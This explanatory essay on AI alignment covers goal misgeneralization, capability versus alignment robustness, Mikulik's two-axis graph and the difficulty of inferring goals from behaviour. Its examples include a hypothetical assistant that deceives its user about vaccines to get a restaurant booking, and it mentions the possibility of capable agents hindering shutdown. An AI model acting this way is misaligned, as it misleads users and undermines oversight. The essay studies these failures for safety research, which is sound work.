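# Robustness of alignment and robustness of capabilities under distribution shift

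## What can go wrong when a trained system meets a new environment?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained system keeps working when conditions differ from those in training. Engineers usually measure it as a single quantity, the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, distinguish two kinds. Capability robustness is how far a system stays competent at pursuing some objective when the environment changes. Alignment robustness is how far the objective that best explains the system's behaviour (its behavioural objective) keeps matching the one its designers had in mind (the intended objective). In a new environment, a system may lose its skill, or it may keep its skill and use it to pursue an objective its designers didn't intend.

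*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical scheduling assistant. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, developers train it to arrange the social life of a user called Alice. She likes to see her friends over dinner, so the assistant learns to book restaurant tables, and she is happy with it. When the pandemic begins, she would rather meet them by video call.

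The assistant's training distribution consists of the situations in which it learned and how often each occurred. In those situations, it received dinner requests, restaurants were open, and there was no contagion. A distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the system meets later. The pandemic is a large and obvious shift. But Shah and colleagues point out that many things stay constant during any training period without anyone choosing them, such as the absence of a major world war or the low price of clean water in rich countries, and that a change in any of them takes the system outside its experience.

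Most of the early examples come from reinforcement learning, in which developers write a reward function that assigns a number to what the system does. An algorithm then adjusts the system's weights (its internal numerical parameters) so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The result is a policy, a rule that takes in what the system observes and outputs an action. A textbook chapter from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, also titled *Goal Misgeneralization*, warns that although reward makes some behaviours more probable and others less, the resulting policy need not have reward as its goal.

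Nothing in Alice's life before the pandemic separates "book a restaurant" from "arrange the meeting where Alice prefers". Booking restaurants is here a proxy goal, an objective that goes with the intended one in training and can come apart from it elsewhere. The pandemic is a distinguishing situation, one in which the proxy goal and the intended objective call for different actions. (The word comes from work on game-playing agents, where *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has "distinguishing levels".)

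Training adjusts the parameters θ of a model f<sub>θ</sub> to achieve a high score s(f<sub>θ</sub>, D<sub>train</sub>) on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well on D<sub>train</sub> but behave very differently on later data, D<sub>test</sub>. Which one training produces depends on inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a given model and algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others, and on chance, such as the random initial values of the weights.

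More accurate feedback on the same data would not determine how a system generalizes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained on labels that are always right to predict whether code is correct. The agent may learn to predict correctness, or to predict what a human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal on the training data, but they diverge on adversarial code that the engineer would mislabel.

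### Two kinds of failure

In a capability failure, the system no longer pursues any objective competently in the new situation. For example, if Alice's assistant received messages unlike any in its training, it might send invitations, cancel them and send them again.

In goal misgeneralization, the system stays competent but pursues an unintended objective, even though its training feedback was correct. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dialogue. Alice asks for a video call, but the assistant persuades her to meet at a restaurant by reminding her of a curry she has been missing and falsely assuring her that vaccinated people cannot catch Covid. After the shift, the assistant can still use language well and model Alice's tastes, but it uses these abilities to get a restaurant booking. "Pursues" here describes behaviour. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the system's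 behaviour only has to amount to doing some task well; the system needs no inner representation of a goal and no desire for it.

Alice is fictional, but the same paper also describes a real agent, MEDAL-ADR, that fails in both ways. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often shares the world and visits the spheres in the right order, so the agent earns reward by following it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past the obstacles and accumulated penalties.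 Both tests used the same policy from one training run, so the kind of failure depended on which feature of the world the researchers changed.

Definitions of goal misgeneralization differ on borderline cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) requires low reward in the new environment and behaviour that appears directed at some other goal. In its best-known example, a game agent trained with a coin always at the end of the level still ran to the end after the coin had been moved. Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new environment. If Alice's assistant had no way to set up a video call, they would count its restaurant bookings as a capability failure, but the same bookings could still count as goal misgeneralization under the first definition.

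Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is more dangerous than a loss of capabilities, because an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has lost its capabilities threatens only accidents. The sphere-visiting agent is a small-scale example. Standing still or wandering at random would usually have earned it a reward of 0 or 1. By competently pursuing the wrong goal, it scored well below zero, since it visited a long run of wrong spheres that it would be unlikely to hit by chance. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, extends the argument to more capable systems. If an agent's skills still work in situations where people try to shut it down, it might hinder them.

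This claim is about how bad things can get, and many wrong goals are harmless. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?". It competently pursued an unintended goal, but this only delayed the user by a few seconds.

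A system whose capabilities fail to generalise can still do serious harm. A driving system that can no longer interpret the road at motorway speed can kill people without pursuing any goal. The textbook chapter holds that such failures leave a system unable to do much damage, which is true of a video game character but much less true of a system that controls something heavy or fast. How much a system controls when its capabilities fail limits the damage it can do. That limit is weaker for a competent system, which may also be able to extend what it controls.

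### Wrong goals and wrong rewards

Reward misspecification, or specification gaming, occurs when the designers reward the wrong thing and the system does what was rewarded. The resulting behaviour can look just like goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues separate the two by how the system scores on its training reward. A system that games a misspecified reward scores highly on it while behaving in an unintended way, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on it in the new situation. The sphere-visiting agent is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, since it kept incurring penalties under the original reward function while it followed the anti-expert.

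The fault in Alice's assistant could lie in its reward or in what it learned from that reward, depending on what its developers chose to score. If they scored each meeting by how well it suited Alice, a dinner obtained by lying to her about vaccines would score badly, so the reward was sound and the fault lies in what the assistant learned. If they scored each meeting by whether Alice said yes, the same lie would get full marks, and the fault lies in the reward. Rewriting the reward would help only in the second case.

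When feedback comes from human raters, it can be hard to tell, even after the fact, whether a failure is due to goal misgeneralization or bad feedback. InstructGPT was an early language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization: if the fine-tuning contained few harmful questions, the goal "give an informative answer" fitted it as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings on such questions had been noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case open. The test by score works only if someone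 knows what score the behaviour would have received.

Much of the literature divides these problems into "outer" and "inner" misalignment. Outer misalignment is a gap between what the designers want and the objective they write down, and inner misalignment is a gap between that written objective and the one the system's behaviour reveals. Goal misgeneralization is a form of inner misalignment.

### New situations and further training

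"Shift" can also mean either giving a system new inputs without changing its weights or training it further, which changes the weights and so produces a different policy. Only the first directly tests robustness in the sense used here, because the same policy faces both the old and new situations. Langosco and colleagues therefore kept the test environment out of training in nearly all their experiments.

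A system with fixed weights can still adapt its behavior. The sphere-visiting agent received its past reward as an input, so a policy whose weights never changed could in principle have responded to the penalties by leaving the anti-expert and exploring. The agent failed to do so because of the policy it had learned, not because its weights were fixed.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied further training and new inputs as separate steps of one experiment. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had further training in a second stage with its own target. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. To test the agents on new inputs, Brown and Young then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes absent from all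 training, and recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, so an agent's training history affects what it does in an unfamiliar maze. But it is the two-object mazes that test how a given policy generalises. Similarly, if a language model stops refusing dangerous requests after somebody fine-tunes it on new data, this shows how easily training can overwrite earlier training, not how the original model would have handled an unfamiliar request.

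Some systems never stop learning, so their weights can change at the same time as their inputs. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees, which regrow faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, trees stayed plentiful and chopping faster always earned more reward. As it became skilled, it cleared the forest, in effect causing its own distribution shift. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to spare trees when they were scarce. Shah and colleagues treat each moment as a test and everything before it as training. On this view, the deforestation is a failure of the current policy under new inputs, and the recovery comes from changed weights. Continued learning does not guarantee recovery, however. In a variant where cleared forests never regrow, the agent drove the trees extinct and had nothing left to learn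 from.

### Terminology

Alignment robustness, objective robustness and goal robustness mean roughly the same thing. When a system loses this robustness but keeps its capabilities, the failure is usually called goal misgeneralization. Mikulik used "capabilities" and "alignment" as the two axes of a graph in a note of August 2019, and Evan Hubinger wrote about objective robustness in 2020. Langosco and colleagues first used the term "objective robustness failure", then adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Rohin Shah.

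Goal robustness, as the textbook chapter defines it, differs from alignment robustness in one important way. The chapter says that a system has goal robustness if the goal it tries to pursue stays the same across distributions. Taken literally, this definition would count Alice's assistant as fully robust, since it pursues restaurant bookings both before and during the pandemic. Alignment robustness measures whether the assistant's goal still matches what Alice's developers intended, and during the pandemic it no longer does.

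Some writers use "inner alignment" only for mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that themselves search for actions to serve an explicitly represented objective. But goal misgeneralization can occur without such a search. Rohin Shah commented on Mikulik's note in a 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter. He preferred to ask only whether a model's capabilities are robust while its objective is not, and to leave aside the "much hairier question" of whether the model performs search internally.

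## What does a two-dimensional robustness graph show?

A single robustness score would show only how much less useful Alice's assistant became to her when the pandemic began. Vladimir Mikulik proposed a graph with two axes instead in *2-D Robustness*, a short note published in August 2019. He had worked out the idea with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger while they were working on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a report on mesa-optimizers. They found no natural place for it in the report, so he published it separately.

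Let the horizontal axis of the graph be capability robustness and the vertical axis alignment robustness. Each corner is then a different outcome. The textbook chapter works through all four with the coin game, in which an agent has to get past lava and monsters to collect a coin:

- **Top right:** the agent avoids the obstacles and collects the coin.
- **Top left:** the agent tries to get the coin but is bad at avoiding the obstacles.
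- **Bottom left:** the agent neither avoids the obstacles nor tries to get the coin.
- **Bottom right:** the agent avoids the obstacles and ignores the coin. This is goal misgeneralization.

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* gave robots that plan by search as a real example of the top left corner. Engineers write the reward function by hand and the robot uses it to compare plans, so it is fairly clear what the robot is trying to do. In a new domain, the robot often scores badly because its search algorithm can't find a good plan.

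On the graph, moving a system to the right makes its capabilities more robust, but this is an improvement only if the system is high enough on the alignment axis. If robustness were one quantity, by contrast, more of it would always be better. Mikulik concluded that robust capabilities are good only to the extent that robust alignment matches them.

He also linked his two failure modes to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures. Benign failures correspond to capability failures, and malign ones to goal misgeneralization. A system that fails benignly may act erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. Benign failures can still be catastrophic when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can. Unlike malign failures, though, they do not systematically push against what people value. Christiano hoped to rule out malign failures even in the worst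 case, but he thought it neither necessary nor possible to do the same for benign ones.

Christiano acknowledged that the distinction between them can be unclear. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies its prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is a failure of capability, but the search then uses the system's full ability to work against what the person really wants. This system would belong near the bottom right of Mikulik's graph, although its failure began with a prediction error.

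### What a single score hides

Some invented numbers illustrate why one score is not enough. Let competence run from 0 to 1. Let agreement with the intended objective run from -1 to 1, where 1 means that the system pursues exactly what its designers intended, 0 means that its objective has no bearing on theirs, and -1 means that it works directly against them. Then let

score = competence × agreement.

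The table gives the score of four imaginary systems, and what it would become if engineers raised one of the two quantities by 0.1.

| Competence | Agreement | Score | Score with competence 0.1 higher | Score with agreement 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | -0.5 | -0.45 | -0.50 | -0.36 |
| 0.2 | -0.5 | -0.10 | -0.15 | -0.08 |

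The top two systems both score 0.09, but an engineer who saw only that score would not know whether to improve a system's skills or its objective. One system is clumsy but has nearly the right objective, so it gains most from better skills. The other is skilled but has nearly irrelevant aims, so it gains most from a better objective.

When agreement is -0.5, more competence lowers the score. Cutting competence from 0.9 to 0.2 raises the score from -0.45 to -0.10, even though the system's objective is as bad as before. This illustrates Mikulik's conclusion that the value of additional competence has the same sign as agreement.

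*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about a policy that plans ahead using a transition model, a learned model of how the world changes in response to the policy's actions. A better transition model should reduce capability failures because the policy's plans will work more often. But if the policy is planning towards the wrong goal, better predictions help it reach that goal. Measures that usually improve generalisation may therefore be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

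The formula gives a completely incompetent system a score of zero, even though incompetence can cause harm. Its lowest score is -1, but Langosco and colleagues argued that a capable agent with the wrong goal is dangerous because it can reach arbitrarily bad states. Both limitations matter when designers have to choose between a system that stops and one that carries on.

### Drawing a system's path

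Mikulik's graph represents a system's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions as one point. To find out whether competence or agreement with the intended objective fails first, a researcher would need to plot a separate point for each size of shift. Suppose she can make test levels of the coin game differ from the training levels by a chosen amount, *d*. At each value of *d*, she measures the agent's competence and agreement and plots them as a point labelled with that value. The line through these points is the agent's path.

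The path normally starts near the top right, because training selects for systems that do well on the training distribution. If the path moves left before it drops, the agent has lost its skill first. If it drops while still far to the right, the agent's objective has diverged from the intended one first. The more robust the agent is in either respect, the larger the distribution shift needed to move the path in the corresponding direction.

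"Degrades first" can still mean more than one thing. As the shift grows, an agent's competence might slip from 1 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while its agreement stays at 1 for the first two steps and then falls to -0.5. Its competence would be the first to decline, but its agreement would be the first to fall below one half. This pattern is quite plausible for goal misgeneralization, since agreement may stay level until a distinguishing situation arises and then fall suddenly.

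The path also depends on the kind of shift. For the sphere-visiting agent, turning the view upside down would move the path left, while replacing the expert with an anti-expert would move it down. Anyone who claims that a policy's alignment or its capabilities degrade first therefore needs to specify what changes in the environment.

Even for a single kind of shift, whether competence or agreement falls further can depend on the scales used to measure them. Suppose competence falls from 1 to 0.7 and agreement, measured from -1 to 1, falls from 1 to 0.5. Agreement has fallen further, by 0.5 against 0.3. Converting agreement to a scale from 0 to 1, by adding 1 and halving, turns the same change in behaviour into a fall from 1 to 0.75, so competence now appears to have fallen further, by 0.3 against 0.25.

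Competence has no natural unit either. If an agent goes from finishing 99 per cent of levels to finishing 90 per cent, its success rate falls by nine percentage points and its failure rate rises tenfold. A researcher could accurately report either figure, but the two would give readers very different impressions of how robust the agent's skills are.

If agreement falls and competence does not change, agreement has fallen more, whatever units the axes use. When both fall, comparing them requires a common unit. One possibility is how much each fall alone would lower the score. In the example above, that is 0.3 for competence and 0.5 for agreement. This comparison is only as reliable as the formula for the score, which is invented here.

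### Hubinger's definitions and their rivals

Mikulik called his axes "something like" capabilities and alignment. Evan Hubinger gave them definitions the following year, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). His starting point is impact alignment. An agent is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. He then splits this into smaller problems:

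outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

An agent is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective even outside the training distribution. It is intent aligned if the optimal policy for that objective would be impact aligned. Hubinger refers to the optimal policy, which is how the agent would behave if it never made mistakes, to exclude mistakes from the definition. An agent has objective robustness if this optimal policy would also be acceptable by the standard of the base objective, his term for the objective the agent was trained on. The base objective is outer aligned if a model that performed optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned.

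During the pandemic, Alice's assistant is capability robust because it is still good at booking restaurants. Assuming the reward is sound, it lacks objective robustness, because an agent that booked restaurants perfectly would serve Alice badly. Hubinger's arrows represent implications in one direction only. A lack of intent alignment does not guarantee harm, since an agent with a terrible objective might be too inept to ever do anything dangerous.

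Mikulik's graph does not measure outer alignment, because he compares the system's objective with the base objective. Hubinger's example of an outer alignment failure is a model trained to maximise the number of paperclips. If that model kept making paperclips skilfully in every new environment, it would be in the top right corner of the graph. It would be at the bottom right if its objective were compared with what its designers would want. In experiments that use the training reward to represent the intended objective, a high position shows only that the system still pursues what the reward measured.

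Hubinger also published a second version of his diagram that groups the same definitions differently. In this version, objective robustness and capability robustness together give robustness, meaning good performance on the base objective in new conditions. Robustness combined with outer alignment then gives impact alignment. This version is the closest to Mikulik's graph because its two kinds of robustness correspond to the graph's axes.

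Readers raised several objections. One commenter asked what performing "well" could mean outside the training distribution. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no agent can do well in every possible environment, so the definition needs some limit on which environments count. The same commenter imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. The researcher's objective is fine but the result is catastrophic, so under Hubinger's scheme the researcher must lack capability robustness. The commenter couldn't see how that was true.

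Another commenter asked whether an objective can be called aligned without saying how capable the agent pursuing it is. A weak robot that tries to beat someone at chess will make good moves, but a much stronger robot with the same objective might drug its opponent's tea. If agreement means how well the robot's conduct suits people, greater competence can lower agreement, so the axes are not independent, although the textbook chapter assumes they are. Hubinger's reference to the optimal policy avoids this problem by judging the objective as if the agent were perfectly competent. But this marks down the weak robot for something it could never do.

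In a comment on Hubinger's post, Rohin Shah doubted that it was worth separating the two kinds of robustness so sharply. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, without a clear divide between the two kinds.

In July 2021 Abram Demski proposed a different split in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*. He wanted intent alignment to refer to the mesa-objective, the objective that a mesa-optimizer represents internally and searches for ways to achieve. He would replace capability robustness with "inner robustness", meaning how well the system continues to achieve its mesa-objective under distribution shift. Outer and inner alignment would then lead directly to intent alignment, and the scheme would no longer include objective robustness. Demski acknowledged that his concept is narrower than Hubinger's, because it applies only to systems that have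 a mesa-objective.

A commenter on Demski's post supported the change with an argument that applies to any attempt to plot the horizontal axis. Suppose an agent's behaviour in an experiment is consistent with three objectives, X, Y and Z. Researchers pick X, change the environment and find that the agent now does badly at X. They might conclude that its skills have failed, but perhaps it was pursuing Y all along. The coin agent, for example, looks incompetent and lands on the left of the graph if researchers score it on coins after the coin has moved, but it lands on the right if they score it on reaching the end.

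The two definitions of goal misgeneralization also classify some agents differently. If an agent skilfully does the wrong thing and could not have done the right thing, Langosco and colleagues' definition puts it at the bottom right of the graph, but Shah and colleagues would count it as a capability failure.

Demski contrasted Hubinger's scheme with a "generalization-focused" approach associated with Shah. In this approach, the first problem is getting the system to behave well on the training distribution, and the second is getting it to generalise acceptably to everything else. Outer alignment here covers only the training distribution, which makes it easier to check because developers can observe the system's behaviour there. It leaves out the scores a reward function would give in situations outside training, which had no influence on the system. Objective and capability robustness remain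 part of the second problem, but the aim is acceptable behaviour, whatever best explains it.

Hubinger's scheme reflects a belief that the worst catastrophes will come from systems pursuing bad objectives. Demski saw a possible advantage in the generalization-focused approach, which relies less on that belief because it counts a disastrous blunder as a failure just as much as a disastrous plan. This is a reason not to assume that the left side of the graph is safe. Hubinger's definitions are still more useful for asking which property degrades first, because that question requires two separate properties.

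### When a confused system is preferable

Mikulik suggested that, for some systems, people might prefer total confusion in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Whether they should depends partly on how much harm incompetence does. This can be added to the illustration. Let *h* be the harm that complete incompetence would cause, on the same scale as the score, so that

score = competence × agreement - *h* × (1 - competence).

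Higher competence now improves the score whenever agreement is above -*h*. For a character in a video game, *h* is close to zero, so lower competence is better as soon as agreement turns negative. With agreement at -0.5, cutting competence from 0.9 to 0.2 improves the score only if *h* is below 0.5. For a car at motorway speed, *h* might well be above 1, in which case lower competence is worse at every level of agreement on the scale.

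Stopping safely is usually better than confusion, because a confused system keeps acting unpredictably. To stop safely, a system has to recognise that its situation is unfamiliar and then hand over control or do something harmless. Alice's assistant could tell her that it doesn't know how to arrange meetings in a pandemic, and she could phone her friends herself. But recognising an unfamiliar situation is itself a skill, and it must keep working when other skills may fail. Whether stopping is safe also depends on the setting, since a car that stops in the fast lane can cause a crash.

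Designers rarely know whether a system's objective will still match theirs, so they have to weigh both possibilities. Suppose a system with competence 0.9 faces an unfamiliar situation. If its objective still matches well, with agreement at 0.9, carrying on scores 0.81. If its objective no longer matches, with agreement at -0.5, carrying on scores -0.45. Stopping scores 0 either way, so the system should carry on if the chance of a good match is above about 36 per cent. If the bad outcome scores -10 instead of -0.45, that chance has to be above about 93 per cent. The case for stopping therefore depends mostly on how bad the worst outcome could be.

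Each time the system stops unnecessarily, it loses the 0.81 it would have earned, and most unfamiliar situations are harmless. If Alice's assistant gave up whenever a restaurant changed its menu, she would soon stop using it. Peter Bailis describes the general problem in *Worst-Case Distributed Systems Design*. He wears a helmet when he cycles to his lab, although it would not save him from an eighteen-wheel lorry, and protection that could would make cycling very awkward. He finds the same trade-off in cars, buildings and processors, where designing for extreme conditions often worsens performance in ordinary ones.

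Incompetence can also help by exposing a bad objective early. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that in real settings a wrong goal may often come with a loss of capability, and that developers are unlikely to deploy such a system. This protection works only if the failure appears during testing. A system would pass if it stayed competent and well behaved until after release, when it first met a situation where its goal and the intended goal call for different behavior.

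A commenter on *2-D Robustness* suggested that capability failures might go away as systems are scaled up, while alignment failures get worse. If so, future systems may keep pursuing the wrong goals in unfamiliar environments where earlier ones would have broken down harmlessly. The commenter offered no evidence, but the possibility is a reason for designers to build in a deliberate stop rather than rely on the system breaking down.

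All these choices require some idea of where a system lies on the graph. Mikulik acknowledged that the usual single score has clear metrics but that there was not yet an obvious way to measure his two axes, and he recommended the graph only as an intuitive framing.

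## Can behaviour alone tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill?

To place a system on Mikulik's graph, a researcher has to say what its goal is and how skilled it is at pursuing that goal. She observes only its behaviour, and different combinations of goal and skill can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose an agent in a corridor with two doors always takes the left one. It might value the left door and pick whatever it values most, value the right door and pick whatever it values least, or value neither and go left out of habit. If its designers wanted it to take the right door, the agent belongs in a different corner of the graph under each explanation.

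| Explanation | Value of left | Value of right | How it chooses | Corner of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Highest value | Bottom right: skilled, wrong goal |
| Minimiser | 0 | 1 | Lowest value | Top left: intended goal, no skill |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Always left | Bottom left: neither |

Watching the agent for longer would not help, because on every one of these explanations it goes left every time.

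### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that this problem is general. The paper is about inferring human preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that the person acts optimally or deviates only through random noise. But human mistakes are often systematic, so Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into two unknown parts. The reward function *R* assigns a number to each action in each state. The planner *p*, which includes all of the person's reasoning and biases, turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

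Their first theorem says that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives. The theorem holds even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible state. Nobody knows this about a person. Engineers can come closer with a trained network, since they can run it on any input they can construct, but the theorem still applies.

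The ambiguity matters to anyone who acts on an inferred goal. Regret is the value lost by not following the best policy for a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function compatible with the agent's behaviour. In the corridor, a helper who must open one door for the agent can do no better than choose at random. It will open the wrong door half the time, so its expected regret is half of the maximum.

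### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They then constructed three "degenerate" pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy π. In the first, the planner always outputs π and the reward is zero everywhere. In the second, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. In the third, the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 instead of 1 for whatever π does. These pairs extend to any behaviour the creature of habit, the maximiser and the minimiser from the corridor.

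All three degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than π, because writing them takes very little code beyond π itself. No compatible pair can be much shorter than π, because applying its planner to its reward function produces π. They are therefore close to the minimum length.

An agent's habits can have a short description even when its behaviour is complicated. Suppose the agent fetches keys and moves furniture to get through left doors. A list of all its habits would be much longer than "it loves left doors", but the list can be shortened to "it has the habit of doing whatever a lover of left doors would do".

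If a plausible planner and reward function fit someone's behaviour, then reversing both gives a pair that fits it too. The reversed pair is only two minus signs more complex, so choosing the simpler explanation cannot reliably separate a plausible goal from its exact opposite.

The result depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which it takes little code to convert one pair into another. They also argue, but do not prove, that any pair people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify human biases in detail, which the degenerate pairs do not. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much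 they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This last argument is the weakest. If a person's behaviour comes from a planner working on a reward, a reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. The reversed pair is harder to rule out, because its length differs from the original's by only a few symbols, and which is shorter can depend on the language.

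### When more environments help

Further observation resolves some ambiguity about goals. If an agent always picks the left door and there has always been a cake behind it, the agent might value the door or the cake. We can distinguish the two by moving the cake behind the right door and seeing which door the agent picks.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity experimental. They contrast it with representational ambiguity, much of which is only a matter of units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They illustrate experimental ambiguity with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, gives a smaller reward and the agent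 passes through it whenever this does not lengthen the journey. The agent's behaviour in a second maze reveals that *y* is rewarding. Its behaviour in a third shows that it prefers *y* when reaching *x* takes at least 11 steps and reaching *y* takes at most four.

Amin and Singh proved that if an experimenter can design environments freely, the number needed to estimate an agent's rewards grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the error allowed in the estimates. They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only move the walls of a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5, even with the best method they tried.

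A similar ambiguity limits training. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, as booking restaurants and following Alice's preferences did, the reward cannot select one over the other. A situation that distinguishes the goals removes the ambiguity, like the second maze or the two-object mazes that Brown and Young used to separate colour from shape.

But Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every maze. Without that assumption, an agent that follows the cake to the right-hand door might love cake, or hate it but choose badly, or just have a habit of walking towards it. An observer can use new environments to narrow down the agent's goal only if they already know something about its skill.

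In research on robustness, it is uncertain whether an agent is still skilled in the new environment. Assuming that it acts optimally would rule out capability failures. For example, an observer who made this assumption about the sphere-visiting agent when its view was upside down would conclude that its goal was to be stuck near the top of the map.

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* suggested measuring capability robustness by first using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from a system's behaviour in the new environment. Researchers would then train a fresh system until it did as well on that reward function, and count the training steps. This measure would rely less on human judgement. But if the first step assumes optimal behaviour, a confused agent will count as an expert at whatever it happens to be doing, and the number of steps will measure only how hard that behaviour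 is to learn.

### The panda and the robot

Another reader of *2-D Robustness* asked whether capability robustness ever fails without objective robustness failing too. Someone replied with an adversarial example, a picture of a panda altered to make an image classifier get it wrong. Such changes are often too small for people to notice. The person who replied said a classifier contains no mesa-optimizer, so only its capabilities could have failed. The reader wondered why this was not a failure of objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

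A third participant traced the error to training. A classifier scores well in training by using any feature that predicts the label, however fragile, and nothing in its training objective makes it fully robust to altered images. If this was not a capability problem, the participant would call it Goodharting, where optimising a measure makes it a worse guide to what people care about. Langosco and colleagues also liken goal misgeneralization to a classifier's reliance on unreliable features, and describe both as competent misgeneralization that works on the training distribution and fails outside it.

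The classifier's error on the panda can be described either as losing its skill at recognising pandas or as keeping its skill at sorting images by fragile features. Labelling images is all the classifier does, so little other behaviour could show which description is right. But the coin agent has to jump over obstacles whether it is heading for the coin or for the end of the level. Researchers can check those jumps without first determining its goal, so the distinction between goal and skill is much more useful for the coin agent.

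The robot that plans by search is also a clearer case, since its engineers wrote the reward function themselves. Many robots plan by making small adjustments to an initial path, and they can get stuck unless that path is already fairly good. The commenter who gave this example conceded that the theoretical problem remains. Someone who assumed that the robot planned perfectly could mistake its weak planning for a wrong goal, because the reward function they inferred from its failed movements would differ from the one the engineers wrote.

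The commenter thought this reading probably went too far. Engineers can check by giving the robot a better starting path or more time to search, without changing its reward function. If the robot then does what its reward function rewards, the original failure was in planning.

The reader then asked why anyone should use two axes instead of one if nobody can split a policy into a planner and a reward. The commenter replied that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown only that behaviour does not determine the split without additional assumptions, not that the split is impossible. People have additional information all the time. They can often tell whether a colleague is incompetent or pursuing a different goal, and with an AI model they can experiment with prompting or fine-tuning.

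If a reworded request or a little extra training gets the model to behave as intended, it probably had the skill already. Shah and colleagues use this idea to define capability. They count a model as capable of a task if engineers can tune it to do the task well much more quickly than a model could learn the task from scratch. "Quickly" has no sharp boundary, and even when the test shows that a model can do the task, it doesn't show what goal the model was pursuing before.

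### How much has to be assumed?

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem also applies to human observers. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which goals are likely.

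People disagree about how many are needed. In the comments on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, one reader described picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this ruled out the reward functions under which he would have preferred to be stabbed or would not have cared. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to rule out. But a vast number remain, and he thought that adding enough examples to leave only the right one would amount to writing that reward function by hand.

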